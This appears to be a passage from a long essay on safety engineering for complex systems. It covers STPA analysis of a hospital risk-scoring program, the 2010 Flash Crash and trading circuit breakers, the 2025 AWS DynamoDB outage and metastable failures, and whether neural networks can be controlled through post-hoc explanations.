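The first step is to **define the losses and hazards**. A loss is anything the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as a patient's avoidable death. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions, such as "a severely ill patient has no place in the programme". An inaccurate score is a possible cause of that state rather than a hazard, and naming it this early could make analysts overlook other causes. Analysts then restate the hazard as a constraint,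 in this case that every severely ill patient must have a place. They can add a second constraint for when the first fails, such as a duty to find patients who have missed out and help them quickly.

Next, analysts **draw the control structure**. The hospital's managers set the cut-off score, the program refers patients, nurses enrol them, and medical records and bills provide the feedback. Drawing the structure can itself expose a flaw. Here, nurses report on the patients they enrol, but nobody reports on the patients the program never referred, who are the ones the hazard concerns.

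In the third step, analysts **look for unsafe control actions**. For each action in the drawing, they consider four ways it could lead to a hazard. The table lists them for the program's referrals.

| Kind of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not act when it should | The program does not refer a severely ill patient |
| The controller acts when it should not | It refers a fairly healthy patient, who takes the last place |
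| The controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | It refers a patient only after an emergency that the programme could have prevented |
| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | It removes a patient because her bills have fallen, although they fell because the programme was helping her |

Finally, analysts **work out why these actions might occur**, and why a correct action might have no effect. For example, a referral has no effect if the hospital has the patient's old telephone number. To explain why the program might not refer a severely ill patient, analysts would look at what it uses as a sign of illness. Suppose it uses the cost of each patient's care, with a cut-off of $10,000 a year. Two patients are equally ill, but one patient's care cost $12,000 last year and the other's cost only $7,000, because she couldn't take time off work to see a doctor. The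 program follows its specification and refers only the first patient.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) discusses a real system with this flaw. The American program, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019, used the cost of care to estimate how ill patients were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would cause it.

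STPA would have prompted them to ask how the program could identify who was ill. But they would still have needed to know, or suspect, that some sick people cost little, and STPA does not provide that knowledge.

Some safeguards depend less on predicting specific failures. The hospital could examine a random sample of patients with low scores, which would reveal severe illness that the program had missed for any reason. It could also require a doctor to review every patient who had two emergency admissions in a year, whatever the score. That rule would miss patients who avoid hospitals, so the random sample is probably the better safeguard.

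### Leveson's case against Perrow and the reliability researchers

Dulac and colleagues credit Perrow with identifying complexity and tight coupling as dangers, but think he was too pessimistic about what engineers can do. They think he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. They agree that added equipment can cause accidents. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also replace a dangerous material, separate two processes or shape connectors to fit only the right socket, and these changes often make a system simpler. Lifeboats save passengers even if nobody predicted why the ship would sink.

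This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that every safeguard adds complexity, but less fair to Perrow, who gave examples of systems that had become safer through simpler interactions and looser coupling. Dulac and colleagues also concede that designers accept complexity because it often makes systems more efficient and lets them do more. The remaining dispute is largely about how much of these benefits people would give up for safety, which Dulac and colleagues say engineers can't settle alone.

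They mainly object that the high reliability school confuses reliability with safety. A worker who breaks a rule to prevent an accident is acting unreliably but safely, and a chemical plant can reliably produce its chemicals while poisoning its neighbours. They also contrast the carriers' well-understood technology with NASA's space shuttle. The shuttle had over 4,000 components in the most critical categories, and NASA had issued more than 3,000 waivers that allowed flights despite unresolved problems.

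They also doubt that leaders can simply put safety first. Before the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, NASA's managers said that safety was the priority, but the agency gave shuttle staff screensavers that counted down to a launch deadline for the space station. Leveson's evidence, however, shares a weakness with the Berkeley group's, because her book's example of a successful safety programme, the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme for submarines, was also chosen for its good record.

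### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Engineers already had methods for finding hazards in advance. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they ask how each part could fail and trace the consequences. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it, often giving each event a probability.

Such probabilities can be badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas mention an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of these batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

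They write that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. In some trials, analysts studied a system without knowing about its past accident, and only STPA led them to the cause. These claims come from the method's inventor and her co-author, who give no figures and direct readers to workshops at their own university.

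Outside researchers have reported more mixed results. In 2015 Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner published an experiment in which 21 students applied STPA, FMEA and fault trees to three systems, including train doors. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements but took these inexperienced analysts longer. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues later compared STPA with FMEA on a collision-avoidance system and got similar results overall, though they found more software hazards with STPA and more component failures with FMEA. Both studies were small, but they give reason to doubt that STPA always catches everything the older methods do, or that it is always faster. They support using it alongside FMEA, especially for systems with a lot of software.

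Neither study measured accidents, and a longer list of hazards prevents accidents only if somebody acts on it. STPA also gives little help with choosing what to fix first because, as *RL-STPA* (2026) notes, it analyses worst cases. Analysts can rank hazards by how bad the losses would be, but they need other evidence to estimate how likely each hazard is.

STPA reduces the need for prediction but doesn't remove it. The third step is manageable because a diagram with 40 control actions gives analysts 160 combinations to consider, four types for each action. The fourth step has no such limit, since an action can go wrong for any number of reasons. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for this step, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to let reviewers look for gaps. This should make omissions easier to notice, but reviewers still can't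 check for causes that no one has thought of.

### When the system changes faster than the analysis

An STPA describes one version of a system. If the hospital needs six weeks to complete it and the supplier updates the program every two weeks, the analysis will be three versions out of date when it is finished. Leveson knows that control structures change, and she and Thomas expect analysts to revise their work, but revisions also take time.

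The hazards identified in the analysis stay valid longer than its third and fourth steps, which depend on who controls what and how. "A severely ill patient has no place in the programme" will still be a hazard after the supplier replaces all the software. The handbook recommends limiting the list to about seven to ten such hazards, which makes it easier to keep current. For the third and fourth steps, the hospital can write down the underlying assumptions, such as "cost is a good guide to illness", and test them regularly. If a test failed, managers would know to revise the analysis before a patient comes to harm.

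This works less well when a change connects the system to something outside the analysis. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the device. The cars could not drive off, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

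The authors use the story to show that a system can go wrong without a broken part, but it also reveals a problem with their method. They advise analysts to draw the system's boundary around what its designers can control. The rental company didn't control ferries, and the ferry operator didn't control the device, so each could have done a careful analysis and still missed the problem. Both might have listed "loss of transportation", but somebody still had to think of a ferry moving a parked car.

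The list of losses also depends on who helps write it. A hospital's managers might list overspending and bad publicity, while patients whom the program never refers may not know the program exists. If nobody speaks for those patients, the later steps can be thorough and still protect the wrong things.

### System safety for machine learning

Parts of STPA are harder to apply to machine learning because the program derives its behaviour from data or from trial and error. *RL-STPA*, which covers reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, observes that the method's steps correspond clearly to the parts of a traditional system, but that analysts have to reinterpret them when the controller is a trained neural network. With ordinary software, an analyst can look up the rule that led to an unsafe command. A trained network may contain no such rule in readable form, so the analyst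 has to rely more on tests of its behaviour.

The first three steps are less affected, because they concern what the controller may do and what information it gets. They also cover the people around the machine. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies STPA to a robot used in breast screening. The paper explains that, for human operators, analysts commonly look for missing or delayed feedback, wrong beliefs about how the system behaves, and faulty instructions.

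Kroll and colleagues argue more broadly that developers' tests measure one component of a system, while safety depends on how people use that component. The AUC in their title, short for "area under the curve", is a common measure of how well a program ranks cases. For a program that predicts high medical costs, it is the chance that a randomly chosen high-cost patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low-cost one. The hospital's program could have an excellent AUC and still leave out severely ill patients who cost little. They argue that tests of a model's fairness or robustness are necessary but have the same limitation.

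They list six lessons from past disasters that they think AI developers have not learned:

- Organisations underestimate risk.
- Incentives favour growth over safety.
- Permanent haste uses up safety margins.
- Staff hide bad news.
- Safe components do not guarantee a safe system.
- Designers push responsibility onto operators and users.

Silicon Valley Bank is cited as an example of hidden bad news. An internal test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank, which responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. It collapsed about two and a half years later, after selling bonds at a loss.

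The cases make the lessons plausible, but Kroll and colleagues chose them because they ended badly. Plenty of firms rush their work and discourage bad news without having a disaster, so the cases can't show how much each habit adds to the risk. Their reading of individual accidents is also disputable. They attribute Chernobyl to interactions between parts that worked as designed, but Perrow did not count it as a system accident.

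Unlike Leveson, they approve of high reliability research and draw on it, and here it fits reasonably well with her method. STPA can identify who needs to know that the hospital's program is missing patients, but only in a certain kind of organisation will a nurse report the problem and a manager listen.

Kroll and colleagues also warn against safety procedures that become rituals. In experiments with teams, appointing a devil's advocate had little effect if colleagues regarded the dissent as a formality. Similarly, a hospital's STPA report might list every unsafe referral correctly and still change nothing if the analyst who wrote it has no power to suspend the program.

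## What happens when programs interact faster than people can follow?

A six-week safety analysis is of little use during a failure that unfolds in seconds. Stock exchanges and large computing services run on programs that react to one another faster than people can follow. Their operators therefore rely partly on rules that stop or slow a process when a measured value crosses a limit, whatever the cause. Engineers and regulators call such a rule a circuit breaker, after the switch that cuts the current when a household circuit is overloaded.

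### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell 5 to 6 per cent in under five minutes, then recovered most of the loss over the next 15 minutes. No news explained either movement. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 p.m. to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) point out in *The Flash Crash* that anyone who looked only at the day's opening and closing prices would have seen no sign of this.

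The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, the American regulators for futures and for shares. It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Traders were already nervous that day about bad economic news from Europe.

1. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.
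2. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They hold few contracts at a time, so they soon sold again, often to one another. In 14 seconds shortly before 2:45:28 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.
3. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.
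4. Buyers disappeared. By 2:45:28 there were orders to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

The selling program used trading volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb. This is normally sensible, but a contract that changes hands five times adds five to the volume without adding any new buyers. Suppose other trading amounts to 10,000 contracts a minute. If each contract the program sells changes hands once, total volume settles at about 11,000 and the program sells about 1,000 a minute. If each one changes hands ten times, volume settles at 100,000 and the program sells 9,000. At twelve times, each round of sales produces a larger one, and the volume never settles. These figures are invented, and real volume also depends on what everyone else is doing, but they show how the program's own sales could make it sell faster.

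Trading volume had stopped being a reliable guide to what the program's designers needed to know, as the water level had at Three Mile Island. The sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes. The same company had sold a similar number of contracts once in the previous 12 months, using methods that took account of price and time, and that sale took more than five hours.

### Disagreement about the cause

Many people suspected the high-frequency traders. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (*The Flash Crash*, 2017) examined every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before it. They identified 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders and found that their trading pattern did not change significantly as prices fell. These accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower intermediaries never held more than 1,500, so neither group could absorb an order for 75,000. Just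 before the market paused, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively while prices fell further. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it.

If the finding is right, these firms' programs didn't need to change for the crash to happen, and an inspector who examined them on 5 May would have found nothing unusual. However, the data cover only completed trades, so they don't show which firms withdrew orders that nobody had yet accepted. That matters because the disappearance of buyers was largely a disappearance of such orders.

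In 2015 American authorities accused a different trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, who worked alone in London. He had tried to make other traders think prices were about to fall by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) found that his false orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders for about two hours that day. One of his programs modified its orders more than 19,000 times in that period to keep them away from the current price. Sarao admitted the findings, including that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders.

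Contributing to an imbalance is less than causing a crash. The findings also came from a settlement, so no trial tested them. Aldrich and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that Sarao could have caused the crash. They reconstructed the full list of waiting orders and found that large orders far from the current price, like most of his, had almost no relation to later price changes. Their simulation supported the regulators' explanation that a large sale in a nervous market caused the crash. But they conceded that if some trading programs reacted to such distant orders, nobody could rule out an effect after the fact.

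The order of events doesn't settle the matter either. Sarao switched off his main spoofing program at 2:40 p.m., a minute or two before the steepest fall, but kept placing other false orders until 2:45. Over about five years he switched that program on 3,653 times without another crash of this kind, so his spoofing was not enough by itself. Neither was a large sale, since the fund company had made one before, nor high-frequency trading, which happened every day. Any of the three might still have been necessary. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", which still seems the best summary.

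The courts could punish Sarao for spoofing without deciding whether he had caused the crash. CFTC (2016) announced penalties of more than $38 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention instead of jail because he had helped the government catch other cheats.

### The five-second pause

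At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's computers stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. An automatic rule triggered the pause because the next trades could have moved the price by more than 6 index points, roughly half a per cent. During the pause traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange executed no trades. It then reopened with an auction, which sets a single price from all the waiting orders. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 2:55 the E-mini was back at its pre-crash level.

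The pause did not require the regulators' explanation, which took almost five months to publish, or the case against Sarao, which came almost five years after the crash. Its designers intended it to prevent a cascade of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once a price falls to a set level. But the rule measured only how far prices might move, so it also worked on a fall that started in some other way.

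It is less certain that the pause caused the recovery. CME Group, which runs the exchange, told American legislators that the E-mini stopped falling at the pause while shares, which had no such rule, continued to fall. This is useful evidence, although CME was defending its own rule. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in a large fund that follows the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later. At about the time of the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the reporting system began to mark them as late. The recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could now tell old prices from current ones.

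Aldrich and colleagues called this idea preliminary and accepted that the pause might also have been needed. The pause came slightly earlier, so it better explains why the fall stopped. Both may have contributed to the rise that followed.

### When halts cause trouble

After 2010, American regulators extended circuit breakers to individual shares and funds. Under a system introduced in 2013, trading in a share pauses for five minutes if its price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a permitted band around its recent average. The system's hardest test came on 24 August 2015, when worries about the Chinese economy led to heavy selling as the American market opened. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts that day in 471 shares and funds.

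Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which own a collection of shares and trade like a share themselves. Traders normally keep the price of a fund close to the value of what it owns. If the fund becomes too cheap, they buy it and sell the shares. Suppose a fund owns 100 different shares and 20 of them have stopped trading. Traders no longer know exactly what the fund is worth, and they can't sell those 20 shares to protect themselves, so they buy the fund only at a large discount or not at all. The fund's price then falls until it hits its own limit, and it stops trading too.

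When such a fund reopened, there might be few orders and a poor price. The new permitted band formed around that price, so a recovery towards the fund's real value could trigger another halt. Some funds stopped several times in one morning. The halts made prices less reliable, and the late opening of many shares was also a problem. Exchanges later changed how trading resumes after a halt.

A limit can also affect behaviour before prices reach it. On 4 January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped all share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market hit both limits that day and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the rule the next day. Economists call the suspected cause a magnet effect, in which people who fear a halt hurry to sell before it happens and so make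 it more likely. Chinese investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency, so it is hard to determine how much the rule contributed.

Trading halts in the United States worked better in March 2020. As the COVID-19 pandemic spread, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 stopped all share trading for 15 minutes on four days. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had worked as intended, although the group consisted of exchanges and financial firms and so was partly judging its own rules. One clear advantage over August 2015 was that all shares stopped and restarted trading together, so no trader had to value a fund while trading in a fifth of its shares was halted.

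The halts of March 2020 didn't restore prices as the pause of 2010 had, because the pandemic was a real reason for companies to be worth less. A circuit breaker can interrupt a fall that feeds on itself, but its measurement doesn't distinguish such a fall from a response to bad news, and it can also interrupt a rise caused by good news. On 9 April 2025, as Interactive Brokers describes, share-index futures jumped after an announcement that the United States would pause new tariffs, setting off several automatic interruptions that delayed buyers who had a good reason to buy.

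### Safe firms in an unstable market

In *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (2022), the sociologists Bo Hee Min and Christian Borch used 189 interviews and fieldwork inside a trading firm to examine whether firms could prevent such events themselves. They concluded that automated markets are prone to normal accidents because they have both properties in Perrow's theory, tight coupling and complex interactions. But they also thought firms could reduce the danger by adopting habits from high reliability organisations.

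On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. It had started using new software that a technician had installed on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders reactivated an old routine that kept buying and selling because it did not track whether it had already traded enough. According to the SEC's later order against the firm, staff who were still looking for the cause removed the new software from the other seven servers, which made matters worse because the old routine then ran on those too. A limit on how much the firm could buy before its system shut down would have stopped the losses early, even if nobody knew about the problem on the eighth server.

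Min and Borch also found a problem that good habits inside a firm can't solve. A careful firm programs its system to stop when prices move strangely, since the data may be wrong or the losses may grow quickly. On 6 May 2010 many firms' systems did this to protect themselves, and together they removed the buyers the market needed. Min and Borch therefore wanted market-wide rules as well as better practice within firms. Perrow's conflict between local freedom and central control takes a different form here, because the firms are competitors and no one commands them all.

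### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other organisations. On 19 and 20 October 2025, an outage at its largest group of data centres, in northern Virginia, disrupted thousands of sites and apps, including Snapchat and the messaging service Signal. The details come mainly from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025).

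DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), a directory that turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. Those machines change all the time, so AWS updates the directory automatically. One program, the Planner, writes new lists of addresses, which AWS calls plans. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, install the plans. The copies run independently in different places so that updates can continue if one fails. On 19 October two of the copies interfered with each other.

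1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the installed one, then began to install it at one address after another. Unusual delays held it up.
2. In the meantime the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly installed one of them.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when it made it, but was now out of date.
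4. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just installed. It deleted the old plan, which was now in use.
5. The directory was left with no address for DynamoDB, and the deletion also prevented every Enactor from installing another plan.

AWS rightly calls this a latent defect, since the designers could have made the Enactor repeat its check just before writing. But none of the three Enactors had broken down, and the race could not have happened with only one. AWS had added the extra copies to make the system more reliable.

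The table shows what happened next, in Pacific time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's address record becomes empty |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the faulty record as the source |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the record |
| 4:14 a.m. | They limit incoming work and begin restarting the machines that manage AWS's servers |
| 5:28 a.m. | Customers can start new virtual machines again, with delays and errors |
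| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off an automatic safeguard that is removing healthy equipment |
| 2:20 p.m. | AWS's main outage ends |

Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and repaired it in 2 hours 37 minutes, but the outage lasted almost 12 hours longer. Most of the extra delay began in EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. To keep control of EC2's physical servers, a management system must check each one every few minutes, using DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, these checks failed and the system gradually lost control of the servers. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to regain control of them all. There were so many servers that attempts expired before they could finish, and each expired attempt added work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers tried several remedies before they slowed the incoming work and restarted selected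 machines, which emptied their queues.

The recovery then caused a new problem. New virtual machines started before they had received their network settings, because another system had its own backlog. Automatic health checks on the equipment that distributes traffic failed, passed and failed again, although much of the equipment was working. In response, a safeguard took some of this equipment out of service, which reduced the capacity to carry traffic. Engineers helped by turning the safeguard off. As with the trading halts of August 2015, a rule that makes sense for one faulty part did harm when it acted on many parts at once.

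Some of AWS's separations limited the damage. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still reach those copies, though they were not fully up to date. But Redshift, a data-analysis service, had a hidden link between regions. A defect sent part of its login check to Virginia, so users in every region were unable to run queries with a common type of login. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, and it could bypass an account-checking system that did not respond. That night, however, the account-checking system returned wrong results, which locked out legitimate customers.

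AWS wrote this account, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* noted that the account did not explain why recovery took so long. The company turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix them. It also planned to limit how much capacity the traffic safeguard could remove at a time. AWS publishes such summaries after outages with broad and significant effects on customers, and in July 2026 this one was the most recent on its list.

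### How an overload can sustain itself

The backlog at AWS fits a pattern that software engineers call a metastable failure, in which a temporary shock pushes a system into a bad state that continues after the shock ends. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named the pattern in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, after reviewing ten years of experience with very large services. They noticed that the cause was often a feature added to make the system more efficient or reliable, such as resending failed requests.

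Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 800. The programs that use it wait two seconds for an answer and, if none comes, repeat the request once. A fault then stops the service for five seconds. When it starts again, 6,400 requests are waiting, of which 4,000 are first attempts and 2,400 are repeats. A request that joins the end of the queue will take 6.4 seconds to reach the front, by which time its sender has stopped waiting.

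The fault has gone and every machine works, but users get no answers because the service is spending all its capacity on requests that have already timed out. Each new request times out and the programs repeat it once, so the service receives 1,600 requests a second instead of 800, and the queue grows by 600 every second. New demand has to fall below 500 a second before the queue can shrink, because 500 new requests and 500 repeats use the full capacity of 1,000. If the programs repeated each request three times, new demand would have to fall below 250 a second.

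Even then, recovery is slow. After ten minutes of overload, the queue holds about 366,000 requests. If demand falls to 400 a second, the service will need another half hour to clear enough of them to answer in time again.

The danger is difficult to see beforehand. At 800 requests a second, the service has a fifth of its capacity to spare and answers everyone quickly, so it looks just as healthy as it would at 400. But at 400, the same five-second fault would clear by itself within seconds of the restart. A manager who moves the service to fewer machines to save money could take it from the safe range into the vulnerable one and see no difference until the next fault.

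Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched public outage reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. They attributed at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade to such failures. Public reports favour large and interesting failures, so they provide little evidence of how common the pattern is in everyday trouble, but it clearly isn't confined to one company. Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, welcomed the attention to the problem but thought Bronson and colleagues had overstated how new it was, since people in control engineering and health care already knew of similar effects.

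Engineers are also trying to predict which services are vulnerable. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing mathematics with simulations to find the conditions under which a service could get stuck, and *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) proposes a simpler model for the same purpose. Engineers can use these methods without foreseeing the original fault, but they need to know the loop that would keep the overload going. Bronson and colleagues regarded protection against unknown loops as an unsolved problem.

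### Keeping control without a diagnosis

The simplest way to end the overload is to discard the queued requests. If engineers empty the queue, programs will repeat the requests they sent in the last two seconds, and the queue will grow to about 1,200. The resulting wait of 1.2 seconds is short enough for the service to recover while demand stays at 800. The restarts at AWS helped in a similar way.

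Engineers can also design the service to immediately reject any request it has no capacity for, which they call load shedding. Suppose that the service comes back with an empty queue and receives 800 new requests and 800 repeats in the first second. It answers 1,000 and rejects 600, about half of which are first attempts that will be sent again. It receives 1,100 requests in the next second and about 873 in the one after that, which it can handle. Around 330 requests fail for good, compared with nearly all of them if the service tries to answer every request. Engineers can also restrict the senders by limiting repeats to a tenth of the number of new requests, which keeps the total from exceeding 880 per second.

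None of these measures depends on why the service stopped, but somebody has to decide which requests to reject. During its outage, AWS delayed some background tasks so it could answer customers who were waiting for an immediate result. That is reasonable for most websites, but it could delay test results at a hospital that receives them as background tasks.

While load shedding deals with a failure that has already begun, a staged release limits how far a bad change can spread. Engineers install a new version on, say, 1 per cent of their machines, compare the error rate with that of the rest, and return to the old version if it is higher. They can look for the bug afterwards. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers around the world without a staged release. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers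 had crashed, according to Microsoft, and many needed repair by hand. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases for updates of that type.

A staged release works best for faults that appear quickly and often. Suppose a new version fails on one request in a million and is first released to 1 per cent of a service that receives 1,000 requests a second. It will handle 36,000 requests in an hour, so the chance of seeing even one failure in that time is about 3.5 per cent. After the full release, it will fail several times an hour. A staged release would probably also have missed the race between AWS's Enactors, because that race needed a rare coincidence of delays.

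Some companies therefore cause failures on purpose, a practice engineers call fault injection or chaos engineering. In the early 2010s Netflix began to use a program called Chaos Monkey, which switched off randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers were available to respond. Later exercises simulated the loss of a whole AWS region. When DynamoDB failed in northern Virginia in September 2015, ten years before the outage described above, Netflix reported only a brief disruption and credited its practice in moving traffic elsewhere. This is the company's own account, but it is believable, because the exercises had prepared staff for the loss of a region, and that preparation was useful even though they hadn't simulated the actual cause.

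Fault injection can also find undocumented dependencies, such as Redshift's on Virginia, but it can't try every combination of failures. A company with 100 services can test the loss of each one in 100 experiments, but testing every pair would take 4,950 and every group of three 161,700. The results also depend on demand. In the example above, the system would recover quickly in a test at 400 requests a second, giving engineers false confidence about how it would behave at 800. A test at 800 would be more informative but could cause the outage they are trying to prevent.

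Stock exchanges have less freedom to experiment, because nobody would let them crash a working market to see whether the halts help. They can test their systems at weekends with simulated orders, which can confirm that a halt starts and ends on time. But the simulated sellers aren't losing money, so the test can't show whether real ones would rush to sell before the limit or stay away after trading resumes.

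## Can a neural network be controlled without being understood?

Engineers at AWS traced their outage to a faulty directory record within an hour because people had written the programs involved and other people could read them. A neural network has no such readable rules. An engineer can print out all of its millions or billions of numbers and still not know why it turned down a loan. Esposito, who regards such networks as non-trivial machines in von Foerster's sense, thinks people can control them by getting them to produce reasons for their decisions. Other researchers want to replace them with simpler models or find the causes of their decisions inside them.

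### What the layers do

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. The first layer works on the input, such as the brightness of each point in a photograph, and every later layer works on the output of earlier layers. Training adjusts the weights until the final output fits the examples.

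A network with two layers can detect whether exactly one of two switches is on. In the first layer, unit A gives 1 if at least one switch is on, and unit B gives 1 only if both are. The second layer subtracts B from A, so the result is 1 when one switch is on and 0 when both or neither are. Neither A nor B alone can detect that exactly one switch is on. Someone who studied only the second layer would learn that it subtracts one number from another, but not what the numbers mean.

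In large networks, a feature such as "this text is in French" usually corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit is part of many patterns. A network can therefore represent more features than it has units, as long as few of those features are active at once.

Esposito wrote in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (2023) that the layers between input and output "work independently of each other", and she had said something similar in 2021. This is wrong, because each layer takes its input from earlier ones. For example, if unit B got stuck at 0, the second layer would give the wrong output whenever both switches were on.

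A weaker version of Esposito's point about many levels is true. Many processes run in parallel within a network, and no single layer contains the cause of a result. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its language models (networks trained on text to predict what comes next) added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum while another calculated its last digit, 5, and later layers combined the two to get 95. The two calculations ran in parallel, but the answer depended on both. Esposito is therefore right to advise against expecting to understand a whole network by working out what each layer does, although her reason is wrong.

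### Explanation as communication

Esposito concluded that people don't need access to the network's workings. She distinguishes transparency, which lets an observer follow what a machine does, from explanation, which she treats as a form of communication. In Luhmann's theory, people communicate without ever having access to each other's thoughts. He called explanations "reformulations with the added benefit of better connectivity". For example, a manager who asks an employee why she cancelled an order wants a further statement that fits his question and lets him agree, object or ask something else, not a description of her neurons.

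A bank that uses a neural network to decide on loan applications could add a second program that gives reasons for rejections. An applicant who learns that her income is too irregular can reply that she now has a permanent job, and an employee can review her case. An auditor can use the program to see how often people with irregular incomes get loans, and neither the auditor nor the applicant has to learn how the network works.

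Esposito accepts that the reasons given for an algorithm's conclusion will usually draw on different information from what the machine used. She sees this as an advantage because designers can add explanations afterwards without simplifying the network and making it perform worse. She also thinks critics apply a double standard when they demand to know how an algorithm reached a conclusion but accept rationalisations from people. In *Transparency versus explanation* (Esposito, 2021), she worries that in law, algorithmic explanations may be too detailed and precise, leaving lawyers less room to interpret and contest decisions.

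A successful explanation shows only that the user could make sense of what the machine communicated, and she doesn't claim that it makes the decision a good one.

Luhmann's theory does not obviously allow a machine to communicate at all. Keenan and Sokol (2023), who build on both Luhmann and Esposito in *Mind the Gap!*, point out that technology does not communicate in his theory, although screens and loudspeakers help people to do so. Whether a machine can communicate affects who must answer for a reason. If the program can't communicate, then the bank is communicating through it, and "your income is too irregular" is the bank's statement.

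### Does the comparison with people hold?

Esposito's argument rests on a comparison that has four steps.

1. People can question and contest one another's decisions without seeing inside one another's heads.
2. They do this by exchanging reasons, which people often produce after a decision and which need not describe how they reached it.
3. A machine can produce reasons of this kind.
4. People can therefore question and contest a machine's decisions without seeing how it works.

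The first step is true. So is the second, but it leaves out why human reasons are worth having. Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant and cites irregular income. Her colleagues share her idea of what counts as a good reason, and would object if she said she disliked the applicant's shoes. They remember her decisions, so they will notice if she approves someone with the same pattern of income next week. If she turns out to have invented her reasons, she may lose her job. She therefore has to make decisions she can defend, even if her reasons don't describe her thoughts.

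A program that writes reasons for another program's decisions has none of this backing unless somebody supplies it. Without information about how the network reached its decisions, the program could cite irregular income in every case while the network decided by postcode, and nothing would make the network change.

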